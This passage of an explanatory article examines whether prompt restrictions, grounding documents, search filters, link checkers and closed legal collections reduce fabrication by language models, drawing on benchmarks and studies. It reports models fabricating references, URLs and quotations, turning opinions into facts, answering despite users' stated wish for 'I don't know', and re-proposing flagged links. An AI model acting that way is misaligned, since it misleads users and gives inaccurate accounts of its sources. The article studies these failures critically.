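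The experiments with penalties are harder to explain by sycophancy. A user who says that a wrong answer loses 100 points and "I don't know" loses none clearly wants the model to decline when in doubt. A sycophantic model should then do so, but the models that Mohamadi and colleagues tested kept answering. A general habit of answering, learned from training that rewards answers, explains this better, though ratings from people who prefer confident answers could be one source of that habit.

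If sycophancy were the main cause of fabrication, it might be enough to tell the model that the user would prefer a correctly labeled conference paper to a false journal article. If the main cause is a habit of answering, the prompt should also change what counts as a complete answer, for instance by letting the model leave fields blank, label a paper as a conference paper or return an empty list.

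## Does "use only the text provided" prevent unsupported claims?

A model can copy from a source in the prompt instead of relying on memory. Google's *Prompt design strategies* illustrates this with a question about a Google Wifi router whose light is slowly blinking yellow. Without any documents, the model gave generic advice that began with restarting the router. When Google added part of the troubleshooting guide and the instruction "Respond with only the text provided," the model copied the two sentences that applied, about checking the cable and perhaps unplugging both devices.

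This example adds both a text and a restriction, and the text probably accounts for most of the improvement. The restriction is only meant to keep out what the model learned in training. It can't remove that knowledge, because the model needs some of it to understand the text. The experiments with cutoff dates also showed that models only partly succeed in ignoring what they know.

### What developers recommend

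The three largest American developers have all published advice to restrict the model this way. Anthropic's *Reduce hallucinations* suggests telling Claude to use only "information from provided documents and not its general knowledge". OpenAI's *Using GPT-4.1* gives the wording "Only use the documents in the provided External Context to answer the User Query." Google's *Gemini 3 prompting guide* has the strictest wording, including "Treat the provided context as the absolute limit of truth".

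None of these guides gives figures for how well the restriction works. OpenAI says its tips come from extensive internal testing, but publishes no results for this one. In an earlier version of its page, Anthropic warned that its techniques reduce hallucinations but "don't eliminate them entirely".

OpenAI also offers a looser version of this instruction, which lets the model add basic knowledge if it is confident. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.5* advises developers to save words like "only" and "never" for rules without exceptions, and to tell the model what to do when evidence is missing. The newest guide, *Using GPT-6.2*, has no advice on restricting answers to supplied text. Newer models may need the instruction less, or OpenAI may have considered other topics more urgent.

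### An early test with tagged text

In *Trapping LLM "Hallucinations" Using Tagged Context Prompts*, Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2023) used web addresses to measure fabrication. They gave seven OpenAI models 1,715 prompts with no accompanying text, each ending with a request for details and sources. They then gave the models another 1,715 prompts with a text in which every sentence ended with a tag such as "(source 3626)". The text matched the question in 245 of these prompts and was about something else in the other 1,470.

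| | Without text | With tagged text |
|---|---|---|
| Web addresses in the answers | 2,445 | 48 |
| Addresses that did not work | 1,605 | 36 |
| Share that did not work | 66% | 75% |

The number of dead addresses fell by 98%, but the few remaining addresses were no more reliable than before. The text seems to have helped by giving the models something else to cite. This benefit apparently didn't depend on a restriction, since Feldman and colleagues describe no instruction to use only the text.

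The researchers also conclude that the tags reduce hallucinations by nearly 100%, but their experiment doesn't support a claim that strong. They counted a response as correct if it contained at least one genuine tag, even if the tagged sentence didn't support the claim. When they told a model to disregard the text and write a poem about kittens, it attached genuine tags to lines about purring and tiny whiskers. They also didn't test untagged text, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the tags from the effect of the text.

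### What the benchmarks measure

FACTS Grounding is the part of the benchmark by Cheng and colleagues that tests whether a model keeps to the document it is given. People wrote its 1,719 prompts (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*). Each contains a document, a request and an instruction such as "External sources and prior knowledge must not be used." The documents average about 2,500 tokens, or a little under 2,000 words.

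Other language models judge the responses. A response fails if even one claim lacks support in the prompt, or if it is too evasive to answer the request. This is a demanding standard for long answers. If one claim in 200 is unsupported, about 10% of responses with 20 claims will contain at least one unsupported claim.

In December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest score, 74.2%. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%, and GPT-5.1 scored 50.0%, well below the older GPT-5's 69.6%. These models are now several generations old. The first version of the benchmark used the same prompts, and *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 Flash led it early on with 83.6%. The second version changed the judges, so its lower scores don't necessarily mean that models became worse at keeping to a document.

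Both teams compared their judges with human ratings, so we can estimate how much the judges' errors matter. Let g be the true share of responses in which every claim has support. If the judges wrongly fail a share a of these and wrongly pass a share b of the others, then

score = g(1 − a) + (1 − g)b

Averaging over the judges in each version gives:

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
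| Supported responses wrongly failed (a) | 11% | 22% |
| Unsupported responses wrongly passed (b) | 45% | 42% |
| Score if every response were supported | 89% | 78% |
| Leader's actual score | 83.6% | 74.2% |
| Share truly supported (g), estimated | 88% | 90% |

On this estimate, the two leaders were about equally good, and a perfect model would have scored only 78% on the second version. The estimate is rough because it ignores evasive responses and assumes that the judges make the same errors with every model. Evidently, either the judges' errors vary between models or evasive responses are common, because o3 scored 36.2%, below the 42% that the formula gives for a model with no supported responses. The judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, may also be biased toward related models. The four highest scores went to those two models and two other Gemini models.

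Vectara's leaderboard measures something similar by having models summarize articles. The company's detection model scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The current set has more than 7,700 articles, up from 1,000, and includes longer and more complex texts, according to Plushcap's *Introducing the Next Generation of Vectara's Hallucination Leaderboard*.

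CodingFleet's *AI Model Hallucination Rates 2026* reproduces results from May 2026. The hallucination rate was 12.0% for Claude Opus 4.7, 10.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and older model than Opus. More capable models therefore don't necessarily stay closer to a text. These figures are secondhand, and differences of a point or two may be due more to the hallucination detector than to the models.

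Vectara's own researchers also found that models often add unsupported information even when they have relevant text (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*). But none of these results shows what effect the restriction has, because the benchmarks didn't run the same prompts without it.

### Testing the instruction by itself

A small test by the company TCG comes closest to this comparison. Its *AI Hallucinates When You Ask The Wrong Question* describes asking models about a document with and without the phrase "according to the document above". With the phrase, every model always kept to the document and declined to answer questions it didn't cover. Explicitly telling the models they could say that the document had no answer made no further difference to accuracy.

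This result is plausible for short documents and simple questions, even though a similar phrase had little effect in the closed-book Wikipedia experiment, where there was no document for it to refer to. But TCG describes its examples as small, and a perfect score on a few questions is weak evidence because a model that makes no mistakes in 20 attempts could still have a true error rate as high as 14%. FACTS Grounding uses harder requests and stricter instructions, and the best models still appear to fail on about a tenth of the requests.

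A proper test would use many documents, with questions that the documents answer fully, partly or not at all. Researchers would ask each question with and without the restriction, then count both the unsupported claims and the unnecessary refusals. No published experiment seems to have done this with current models.

### When the text answers only half the question

Here is an invented passage:

> The trial followed 2,400 women over 70 for three years. Half took vitamin D and half took a placebo. There were 31 hip fractures in the vitamin D group and 34 in the placebo group. Dr. Lind, who led the trial, said that women with a normal diet "probably don't need" the supplement.

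Suppose a user asks, "Using only this passage, did vitamin D prevent hip fractures, and did it have side effects?" The passage has evidence on fractures but nothing on side effects. A supported reply would be:

> Hip fractures were almost equally common in the two groups, with 31 among women taking vitamin D and 34 among those taking a placebo. The passage has no information about side effects.

An unsupported reply might be:

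> Vitamin D made little difference to hip fractures (31 against 34). It had no side effects, although very high doses can raise calcium levels. Older women don't need the supplement.

The fracture figures are fine, but the rest contains three errors. "It had no side effects" treats missing information as a negative finding, and OpenAI warns against turning an absence of evidence into a factual "no". The remark about calcium is true, but it comes from the model's training rather than the passage. The last sentence is based on the passage, but it turns Dr. Lind's cautious opinion about women with a normal diet into a fact about all older women.

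### How often models fill the gap

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied what models do when a text lacks the answer. They call a text sufficient if it contains enough information for a definite and plausible answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to tell which country he lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille.

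In one study, each question in three collections came with a text, and Gemini 1.5 Pro labeled whether the text was sufficient to answer it. In one collection, it labeled 55.4% of the texts insufficient. When the text was insufficient, the models tested often gave a wrong answer instead of declining.

Adding text even made models decline less often overall:

| Model | Declined without text | Declined with text |
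|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |

Some of this fall is desirable, because many of the texts contained the answer. Gemini's 100% also seems specific to this prompt, since models normally try to answer at least some questions from memory. But Joren and colleagues suggest that simply being given a text may make a model more confident, which would be a problem when the text is on the right subject but lacks the answer.

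Feldman and colleagues got a more encouraging result with mismatched texts. The models mostly replied that the text had nothing to do with the question. They probably did better because it is much easier to notice that an article about continents can't explain how a chess queen moves than to notice that a report on a vitamin D trial never mentions side effects.

The best models also answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the text was insufficient. Some of these answers were lucky guesses at yes-or-no questions, and many came from the models' own knowledge. Joren and colleagues count such answers as successes, because they want a model to combine the text with what it knows. If a prompt restricted the models to the text, the answers from memory would be unsupported claims. The experiment therefore shows how strongly models tend to fill gaps in the text, but not how much a restriction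 would reduce that tendency.

### When the text contradicts what the model learned

A restriction matters most when the text and the model's training disagree. Google gives the example of a prompt in which crabs are fictional. It warns that the model may revert to what it learned in training, and recommends telling the model that the supplied text is the only source of truth.

Real documents rarely contradict basic facts, but some differ from what is most common in the training data, as non-US neuroradiology guidelines do. MedGemma hardly ever followed these guidelines when the prompt only named them, whereas other models mostly followed a guideline supplied as a PDF. Supplying the text thus seems to work far better than naming it, though the difference in models may explain part of the gap.

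Tests differ on whether following the text can count as an error. FACTS Grounding requires a model to keep to the document even where the document conflicts with outside knowledge. In the tests by Joren and colleagues, a model that repeated an answer from the text could count as wrong if the answer key disagreed with it.

Users may want something between the two. If a pasted report recommends 8,000 units of vitamin D a day instead of the intended 800, a strictly restricted model ought to report 8,000. A more useful reply would add that the figure looks like a misprint. Google's strict wording rules this out because it bars the model from using its own knowledge or common sense. Letting the model flag a conflict seems safer for medical and similar documents, as long as it keeps the warning separate from its account of the text.

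### Long documents

Most FACTS Grounding documents are a few pages long, and none exceeds 32,000 tokens. Many users now paste in much longer texts. OpenAI reports that GPT-4.1 was very good at finding a single item in up to a million tokens, but that its performance can fall when it has to retrieve many items or reason about the whole text. Telling a model to use only the text provided doesn't help with this, because a model that overlooks the relevant paragraph may decline to answer or answer from memory.

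A model can also ignore the restriction because of where it appears in the prompt. Google warns that Gemini 3 may drop a prohibition that comes too early in a complex prompt, and advises putting it at the end. OpenAI found that GPT-4.1 did best with instructions both before and after a long text, and that instructions given only once worked better before the text than after it. The two companies' advice conflicts on where to put a single instruction, so repeating it in both places is safer.

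For documents of more than 20,000 tokens, Anthropic recommends having the model extract word-for-word quotes first. The user can then search the document for each quote. Anthropic noted in older guidance, *Minimizing hallucinations*, that extracting quotes works less well for texts of under 300 words. A quote that exists may still not support the claim, as happened with the small OpenAI models' clinical quotes, but the reader can use it to find the passage to check.

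### Interpretation that the text does not contain

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested document tools on a journalism task. They collected 300 news articles, legal documents and academic papers about the attempt to ban TikTok in the United States. They wrote five queries, ranging from broad to very specific, and put them to ChatGPT with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers from uploaded documents and cites them. They ran the queries with 10, 100 or 300 of the documents, but ChatGPT could take no more than 100.

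| Tool | Responses | With a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 10 | 4 (40%) |
| Gemini | 15 | 6 (40%) |
| NotebookLM | 15 | 2 (13%) |

Hagar and colleagues conclude that the choice of tool matters more than the wording of the prompt. The sample is too small to support this. If the tools were equally reliable, chance would produce a gap at least this large between NotebookLM and the other two about 15% of the time. The researchers varied how specific the queries were, but didn't compare queries with and without a restriction. On the most specific query, ChatGPT and Gemini hallucinated whether they had 10 documents or many more, so input length can't be the only cause.

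The 12 faulty responses contained about 36 hallucinations, most of them unsupported interpretation. For instance, models claimed that an article was for a general audience when nothing in it indicated this. They also stated a senator's opinion about TikTok's dangers as fact, much as the unsupported reply above did with Dr. Lind's opinion. Hagar and colleagues call this "attribution drift".

Outright invention was rarer, but several hallucinations were made-up quotations, which in a newspaper would be about as serious as an invented source. In one response, ChatGPT presented the proposed ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, a claim absent from the document it cited. One researcher labeled all the responses, so another might have drawn the line between summary and interpretation differently.

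"Use only the text provided" is a poor way to prevent attribution drift. A model that repeats the senator's opinion as fact has still used only the text, and its answer would pass a check that looks for the same words in the document. A more specific instruction might work better, such as "Say who made each claim, and keep words like 'probably'." In guidance from December 2025, OpenAI similarly suggests having the model reread legal, financial and safety-related answers for claims the text doesn't support and for overly strong language, then soften them. OpenAI gives no figures for this either.

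### Refusing questions that the text does answer

A strict restriction can also stop a model from giving a correct answer. Suppose a report gives a company's revenue as $12 million and its costs as $9 million, and a user asks for the profit. The report doesn't state the answer, $3 million, but it follows from those two figures. Google warns that adding "do not infer" to such a question may make Gemini fail at basic arithmetic or at combining facts from different parts of a document. It recommends telling the model to calculate and draw conclusions from the text, but not to bring in outside information.

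The same guide's strict prompt contradicts this advice by telling the model not to infer anything and to say that the information is unavailable unless the exact answer appears in the text. A developer who copied it might well get fewer unsupported claims, but also refusals to make simple inferences, such as subtracting 9 from 12.

A model can also avoid unsupported claims by being vague. In an example from Jacovi and colleagues, a user asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter, and the model answers that the company "faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue". The document supports this answer, but the answer doesn't explain why revenue fell. FACTS Grounding disqualifies such responses, whereas they would score well on a test that counts only unsupported claims.

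One way to limit both errors is to check whether the text is sufficient before the model answers. Joren and colleagues tested this check on 115 deliberately difficult examples that people had labeled. With one worked example in its prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly judged whether the text was sufficient in 93% of them. It wrongly rejected about 4 of 62 sufficient texts and wrongly accepted about 4 of 53 insufficient ones, as calculated from the published scores. A system that declined whenever the model judged the text insufficient would refuse about 6% of the answerable questions in that sample.

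Such a system would also lose the correct answers that models give from their own knowledge. Joren and colleagues therefore combined the check with the model's confidence in its answer, and let the developer choose how often the system should decline. Among the questions the system answered, this raised the share of correct answers by 2 to 10% for Gemini, GPT and Google's open model Gemma. This is a sensible compromise for someone who wants the best available answer, but someone who needs every statement to come from the document, such as a lawyer summarizing a contract, is better served by the stricter check, despite the extra refusals.

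## Does limiting web search to chosen sites or publishers prevent fabrication?

Someone who has no document to paste in can have the model search the web and limit where it looks. The simplest way is to write "use only government sites" in the prompt, but the model may not follow it. A stricter way is to set a filter, a list of permitted or forbidden sites that the search software applies to its results. A filter doesn't depend on the model following instructions, but it controls only what the search returns. The model can still answer without searching, or write something the search results don't support.

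### What current filters do

OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for developers, gives the example of a question about how doctors use the drug semaglutide to treat diabetes. The filter allows results only from PubMed, a register of clinical trials, the World Health Organization and two US health agencies. Developers can allow up to 100 sites or block up to 100. Other services have similar controls:

- For Claude, a developer can allow sites or block them, but not both in the same request, according to Anthropic's *Web search tool*.
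- For Gemini, Google Cloud's *Grounding with Google Search* describes a list of sites to exclude. With a search service from another company, developers can also include chosen sites or whole endings such as .gov, as Google Cloud's *Grounding with Parallel Web Search* explains.
- Perplexity's search takes up to 20 sites, all allowed or all blocked, according to documentation from the software project TanStack.
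- In ChatGPT, ordinary users can choose sites for deep research, a mode that runs many searches and writes a long report. OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT* explains that a further setting turns the limit into a mere preference for those sites. OpenAI added the choice of sites when it moved the mode to GPT-5.2, as The Decoder's *OpenAI's Deep Research now runs on GPT-5.2* reported.

A list of excluded sites is little help to someone who wants only government pages, because they would have to list every other site on the web. Even a list of permitted sites is a crude way to select for quality. PubMed includes small, weak trials as well as large, careful ones, and peer-reviewed journals appear on far more than 100 publishers' sites.

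Site filters can also leave gaps. According to Anthropic's *Server tools*, a developer can filter Claude's searches by part of a site, such as example.com/blog. But the separate tool that opens pages matches only whole domains, so blocking the blog would keep it out of the search results without stopping Claude from opening its pages.

A few users have reported that filters fail. In *Web_search filters.blocked_domains appears to be ignored in some cases*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer found blocked sites among the sources in 13 of 213 tests. The number ranged from 5 to 65 across runs. Another user could not reproduce the problem, and the developer did not see it again in two or three later runs.

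*Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, Raw*, one person's notes on testing the tool, reports worse results. A list of allowed sites worked once, and a list of blocked sites never worked. The one success may have been a coincidence, because it came from an older version of the tool that OpenAI says doesn't support filters. In the other tests, the software rejected the setting, which is less dangerous than ignoring it because the developer sees an error.

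These reports are too few to show how reliable filters are, but they are a reason to check whether a filter worked. OpenAI's software can list every web address the model consulted, so a developer can compare that list with the filter.

### What a filter leaves to the model

To give an accurate answer from the chosen sites, a model has to search, use results from those sites, cite pages it found and report them correctly. If each step succeeds 90% of the time, independently of the others, all four succeed in 0.9⁴, or 66%, of answers. A perfect filter makes the second step certain, which raises the figure to 0.9³, or 73%.

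The 90% figure is hypothetical, and real rates vary between models and tasks. But the calculation shows why even a filter that works perfectly may improve answers only modestly. A filter helps most when the model's main fault is using the wrong sites.

### Answering without a search

Search-enabled models don't search for every question. According to Anthropic, Claude searches when a question depends on current or changing information, or when the user asks it to look something up. It answers directly when stable knowledge, such as established facts and the fundamentals of science, is enough. Whether vitamin D prevents fractures could be either kind of question.

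If the model does not search the web, a filter has no results to act on, and naming a source in the prompt has no more effect than it would in a closed-book setting.

*The attribution crisis in LLM search results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often search-enabled models answer without searching. It used 13,929 answers to questions people asked on the comparison site LMArena in March and April 2025. The logs recorded no search for 15.6% of the answers. For Google's Gemini models the share was 34%, and for OpenAI's GPT-4o models it was 24%. The other answers in the sample came from Perplexity's models, so those models must have searched nearly every time.

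The 24% figure for GPT-4o may be too high. OpenAI says its search models of this type always search before they respond, and Strauss and colleagues suspect that OpenAI left some visited pages out of the logs. At least some of the 24% may therefore be searches that the logs didn't record.

Many of the other answers may not have needed a search, since the questions included requests for creative writing. The study also didn't check whether the answers were accurate, so it can't show that answers written without a search contained more fabrication. But readers often couldn't tell where an answer came from. On questions about health and relationships, 94% of Gemini's answers and 26% of GPT-4o's had no citations.

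Developers can avoid this problem more easily than ordinary users can. The developer who reported the leaking filter had set OpenAI's software to require a search. Google Cloud warns that Gemini may return a response without source links, for instance if the search found nothing relevant enough, and that such a response isn't based on the search. An application could reject these responses automatically. Someone using a chatbot can ask it to search and then check that the answer has links.

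### Asking for published papers with search turned on

Buchanan and colleagues, whose earlier economics study tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, reused the same prompts in April 2025 with a version of GPT-4o that could search the web. *Counting Hallucinations by Web-Enabled LLMs*, from Economist Writing Every Day, reports that at least a third of the references were not real, which is no better than GPT-3.5 had done without search.

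GPT-4o was told to "include citations from published papers" and to give the author, year and journal for each, but it still cited weaker sources such as Investopedia, a website that explains financial terms. It also got the details of some of these sources wrong.

A filter would affect the Investopedia citations and the invented papers differently. Citing Investopedia openly breaks the constraint, and a filter that allowed only publishers' sites would have removed it from the results. An invented paper can't come from any single search result, so the model presumably wrote it from memory or mixed details from several results, and a filter doesn't prevent either. A filter might even make inventions more common if the permitted sites returned few results and the model made up papers to fill the gap.

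The experiment shows that neither search nor a plainly worded request for published papers was enough to make GPT-4o's references reliable. It doesn't show how often GPT-4o searched before writing a reference, or what it would have done without that request. It also doesn't isolate the effect of search, because it compares a newer model that can search with older ones that couldn't.

One reader objected that the study tested only GPT-4o, which they considered too poor a model to use. Economist Writing Every Day's *Hallucination as a User Error* (2025) quotes this objection and predicts that people will increasingly blame the user for choosing the wrong model, writing a poor prompt or giving the model an unsuitable task. The objection is fair about the rate of fabrication, because better models probably invent fewer references. But the prompt was not obviously at fault, as it stated exactly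 what kind of source the user wanted.

### Links to pages that never existed

A search-enabled model can also invent the web address it cites. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked about 23,000 addresses that ten models gave in answer to 100 research questions. Their software tried to open each address and looked for any that failed in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The team counted a failed address as invented if it had no archived copy, since a copy would show that the page had once existed.

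| Model with search | Addresses | Invented | Dead but once real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 641 | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,735 | 3.2% | 5.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 3.5% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2,433 | 4.6% | 0.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1,609 | 4.8% | 1.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 402 | 8.7% | 0% |
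| GPT-4o | 387 | 8.8% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 13.3% | 5.2% |

Gemini's deep research gave 113 web addresses per question, and about 15 of them were invented in a typical report. OpenAI's gave 41, of which one or two were invented.

Rao and colleagues tested too few agents, with results too different, to support their general conclusion that deep research agents invent web addresses more often than models that do a simpler search (10.7% against 4.8%). Of the two agents, Gemini's produced about nine-tenths of the invented addresses, and OpenAI's did better than most of the models that did a simpler search.

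The last column may be better evidence of how the models work. Search engines sometimes list pages that no longer exist, so a model that copies addresses from its search results should cite a few dead pages that were once real. The four GPT models cited no such pages among about 1,400 addresses. Rao and colleagues suggest that these models may not have taken the addresses from search results, although nobody outside OpenAI can confirm this.

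If they are right, a site filter offers little protection against invented addresses, because it removes only real pages from the results. A model could still invent an address on a permitted site. To someone who asked for government sources, a false .gov address would look more convincing than one on an unknown blog. The researchers didn't test the models with a filter, so it is unclear how often this would happen.

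The true rates of invention could be lower than those in the table, although Rao and colleagues call their figures lower bounds. The archive doesn't hold every page, and their method counts a real page as invented if it disappeared without being archived. The software also counted timeouts and most error messages as failures. When the team used a real browser to recheck 600 addresses that a later version of the software couldn't classify, 89% either worked or led to a page that existed but blocked access.

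### Which fields have the most dead links

The same team put 2,177 questions from 32 fields to three newer models and collected 168,021 web addresses. This time they reported all addresses that failed, whether invented or out of date. Overall, 8.2% failed, ranging from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology.

Differences between models were larger. In healthcare and medicine, 17.4% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's addresses failed, compared with 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In mathematics, only 4.0% of Claude's failed. The field therefore seems to matter mostly in combination with the model. Naming the field in a prompt would not change this, because the questions were already about their fields.

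GPT-5.1's choice of sources is a better argument for a filter. About 18% of its links were to Reddit, compared with less than 1% for each of the other models, even though experts had written the questions. Blocking Reddit would be easy and would help someone who wanted medical evidence rather than other people's opinions. It wouldn't reduce invented pages, since the Reddit links that the researchers tried by hand worked.

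### Letting the model check its links

An automatic check deals with invented addresses more directly than a filter does. Rao and colleagues gave the models a small program, urlhealth, that tests whether an address works and, if not, whether the archive has a copy. On 435 of the questions, the models could use it to check their links and replace bad ones before finishing the answer.

| Model | Failed links before | Failed links after | Confirmed working after |
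|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 88.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 79.3% |

Most of the links that neither failed nor were confirmed led to sites the program couldn't assess, for example because of a paywall. The paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links were invented, which doesn't entirely agree with its figure of 0.6% for links that failed. Even so, the improvement is far larger than any effect of prompt wording on invented references.

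Part of the improvement may come from giving fewer links. GPT-5.1 gave about 11 links per question with the program, compared with 46 in the main test. Most readers would find 11 working links more useful than 46 links that include several broken ones.

The check also depends on how well the model responds to its results. The small model GPT-5-nano ran the program but kept proposing addresses the program had flagged, sometimes for up to 14 rounds of correction, and 7.5% of its final links failed. An application could avoid this by deleting bad links automatically instead of relying on the model to replace them.

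A model that has to replace a dead link may choose a page that is on roughly the right subject but doesn't support the sentence it is cited for. Rao and colleagues didn't compare the pages with the claims, so their results could have missed cases where a real but unsupportive page replaced an invented address.

### Wrong details in references to real papers

Search also doesn't ensure that a model copies a reference correctly. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers. The models had to search for each paper and write its full reference in BibTeX, a standard file format. This should be much easier than finding suitable papers on a topic, because the user has already identified the paper.

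The models got 83.6% of the details right, but only 50.9% of the references were right in every detail. If errors fell at random across the eight or so details the researchers scored in each reference, fewer than a quarter of the references would have been fully correct, so errors tended to occur together. Often the authors, title and venue were all wrong, which suggests the model had described a different paper. In other references, a single detail was wrong, such as a page number.

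Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for papers from 2025 and 2026 than for famous older ones. Rao and Callison-Burch infer that the models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. That is plausible, but famous papers are also easier to find, and search engines may not have indexed the newest ones yet. Indexing seems to matter, because in the same study GPT-5 got 59.7% of the details right for AI papers from 2025 and 34.6% for those from 2026. Memory can't explain that difference, since OpenAI puts GPT-5's knowledge cutoff at October 2024, before either group appeared.

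Search reduces the problem with date windows but does not eliminate it, because the models still make the most mistakes on the newest papers.

In a second step, software fetched each paper's official record from a bibliographic service, and the model revised its first version of the references to match. This raised the share of fully correct references from 50.9% to 78.3% and introduced errors into only 0.8% of the details that had been right. When the model searched and consulted the official record in a single step, the gain was smaller, and 4.8% of the details that had been right became wrong.

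This procedure constrains the source by requiring the details to come from a named database, and software helps to enforce this. The results probably overstate the benefit somewhat, because the researchers had used the same retrieval program to compile many of the correct answers. However, they also cross-checked those answers against other databases, so the improvement is probably real.

### Legal tools that search only a closed collection

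The strictest limit is to let a model search only one collection that experts maintain. Companies that sell legal research tools do this. LexisNexis advertised "hallucination-free" linked citations, and an executive at Thomson Reuters said the method reduces hallucinations "to nearly zero".

Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested these claims with 202 legal questions that they had registered publicly beforehand. The set included ordinary research questions, questions about recent changes in the law, factual questions about cases, and questions based on a false premise. The researchers tested Lexis+ AI from LexisNexis, and Westlaw's AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI from Thomson Reuters.

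The researchers counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support the claim. This definition covers much more than fabrication, including ordinary legal errors. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

By this standard, the three tools hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. All did better than GPT-4 without search. Lexis+ AI was the most accurate, with 65% of its responses both correct and properly supported. Westlaw's tool reached 42% and hallucinated nearly twice as often as the other two.

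Ask Practical Law AI searched the narrowest collection, about 90,000 documents written or selected by Thomson Reuters' own legal editors. More than 60% of its responses were incomplete. Its hallucination rate looks low when measured against all the questions, but it is much higher among the complete answers:

| Tool | Hallucinated, per question asked | Hallucinated, per complete answer |
|---|---|---|
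| Lexis+ AI | about 17% | about 21% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | about 17% | more than 42% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | about 33% | about 44% |

The last column is calculated from the published rates. It suggests that a narrow collection can reduce wrong answers mainly by reducing how many questions the tool answers. But the tools also differ in their software, and some questions concerned cases that Practical Law's guides may not cover. If the guides don't cover them, declining to answer would have been right.

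These were early versions of the tools, which the companies had launched between October 2023 and January 2024. Westlaw's appears to have used GPT-4. Current versions may be much better, but the study still shows which errors a good collection doesn't prevent.

### Real sources that don't support the claim

In one test, the researchers asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional. The tool correctly cited a real case, but a different judge had written the opinion. The case was also hardly notable, since only one other source had ever cited it. Although the tool had access to a reliable collection, it answered as if Wilgarten existed.

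In another response, Lexis+ AI relied on a real case that described the Supreme Court's abortion ruling in *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The linked case had not itself been overturned, but the Court had overruled *Casey* in 2022, so the answer was wrong. A collection of genuine rulings can still contain outdated ones. Magesh and colleagues point out that search software usually looks for similar wording, which doesn't reveal whether a ruling is still in force or applies in the right state.

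Outright fabrication also still occurred, as when Westlaw's tool described a paragraph in the federal bankruptcy rules that does not exist. The tool's collection presumably included the real rules, so the error came from how the model used the collection.

LexisNexis's advertised claim to be "hallucination-free" could be true if it means that every link leads to a real legal document. Magesh and colleagues object that, by this standard, a tool that answered every question by citing *Brown v. Board of Education*, the ruling against school segregation, would also be free of hallucinations. Similarly, a site filter can guarantee that a page belongs to a chosen publisher, but the page may be irrelevant or outdated, or the model may misreport it.

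Such errors take longer to find than invented cases, because the reader has to open the source and understand it. Software can do some of this work. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test in which GPT-5 could search legal databases and the web while checking legal citations. These are the shares of faulty citations it caught:

| Fault in the citation | Caught |
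|---|---|
| The case does not exist | 100% |
| The case name doesn't match | 97.1% |
| The quotation is wrong | 82.6% |
| The case doesn't say what the citation claims | 84.0% |

With search, GPT-5 caught 82.8% of the faulty citations overall, nearly 20 percentage points more than without it. A lawyer would also need to know how often it flags good citations, since too many false alarms would make the check impractical. But even with few false alarms, about one in six misrepresented cases would get through. A lawyer who used such a check on a brief would not need to worry much about invented cases and could spend the time reading the real ones.
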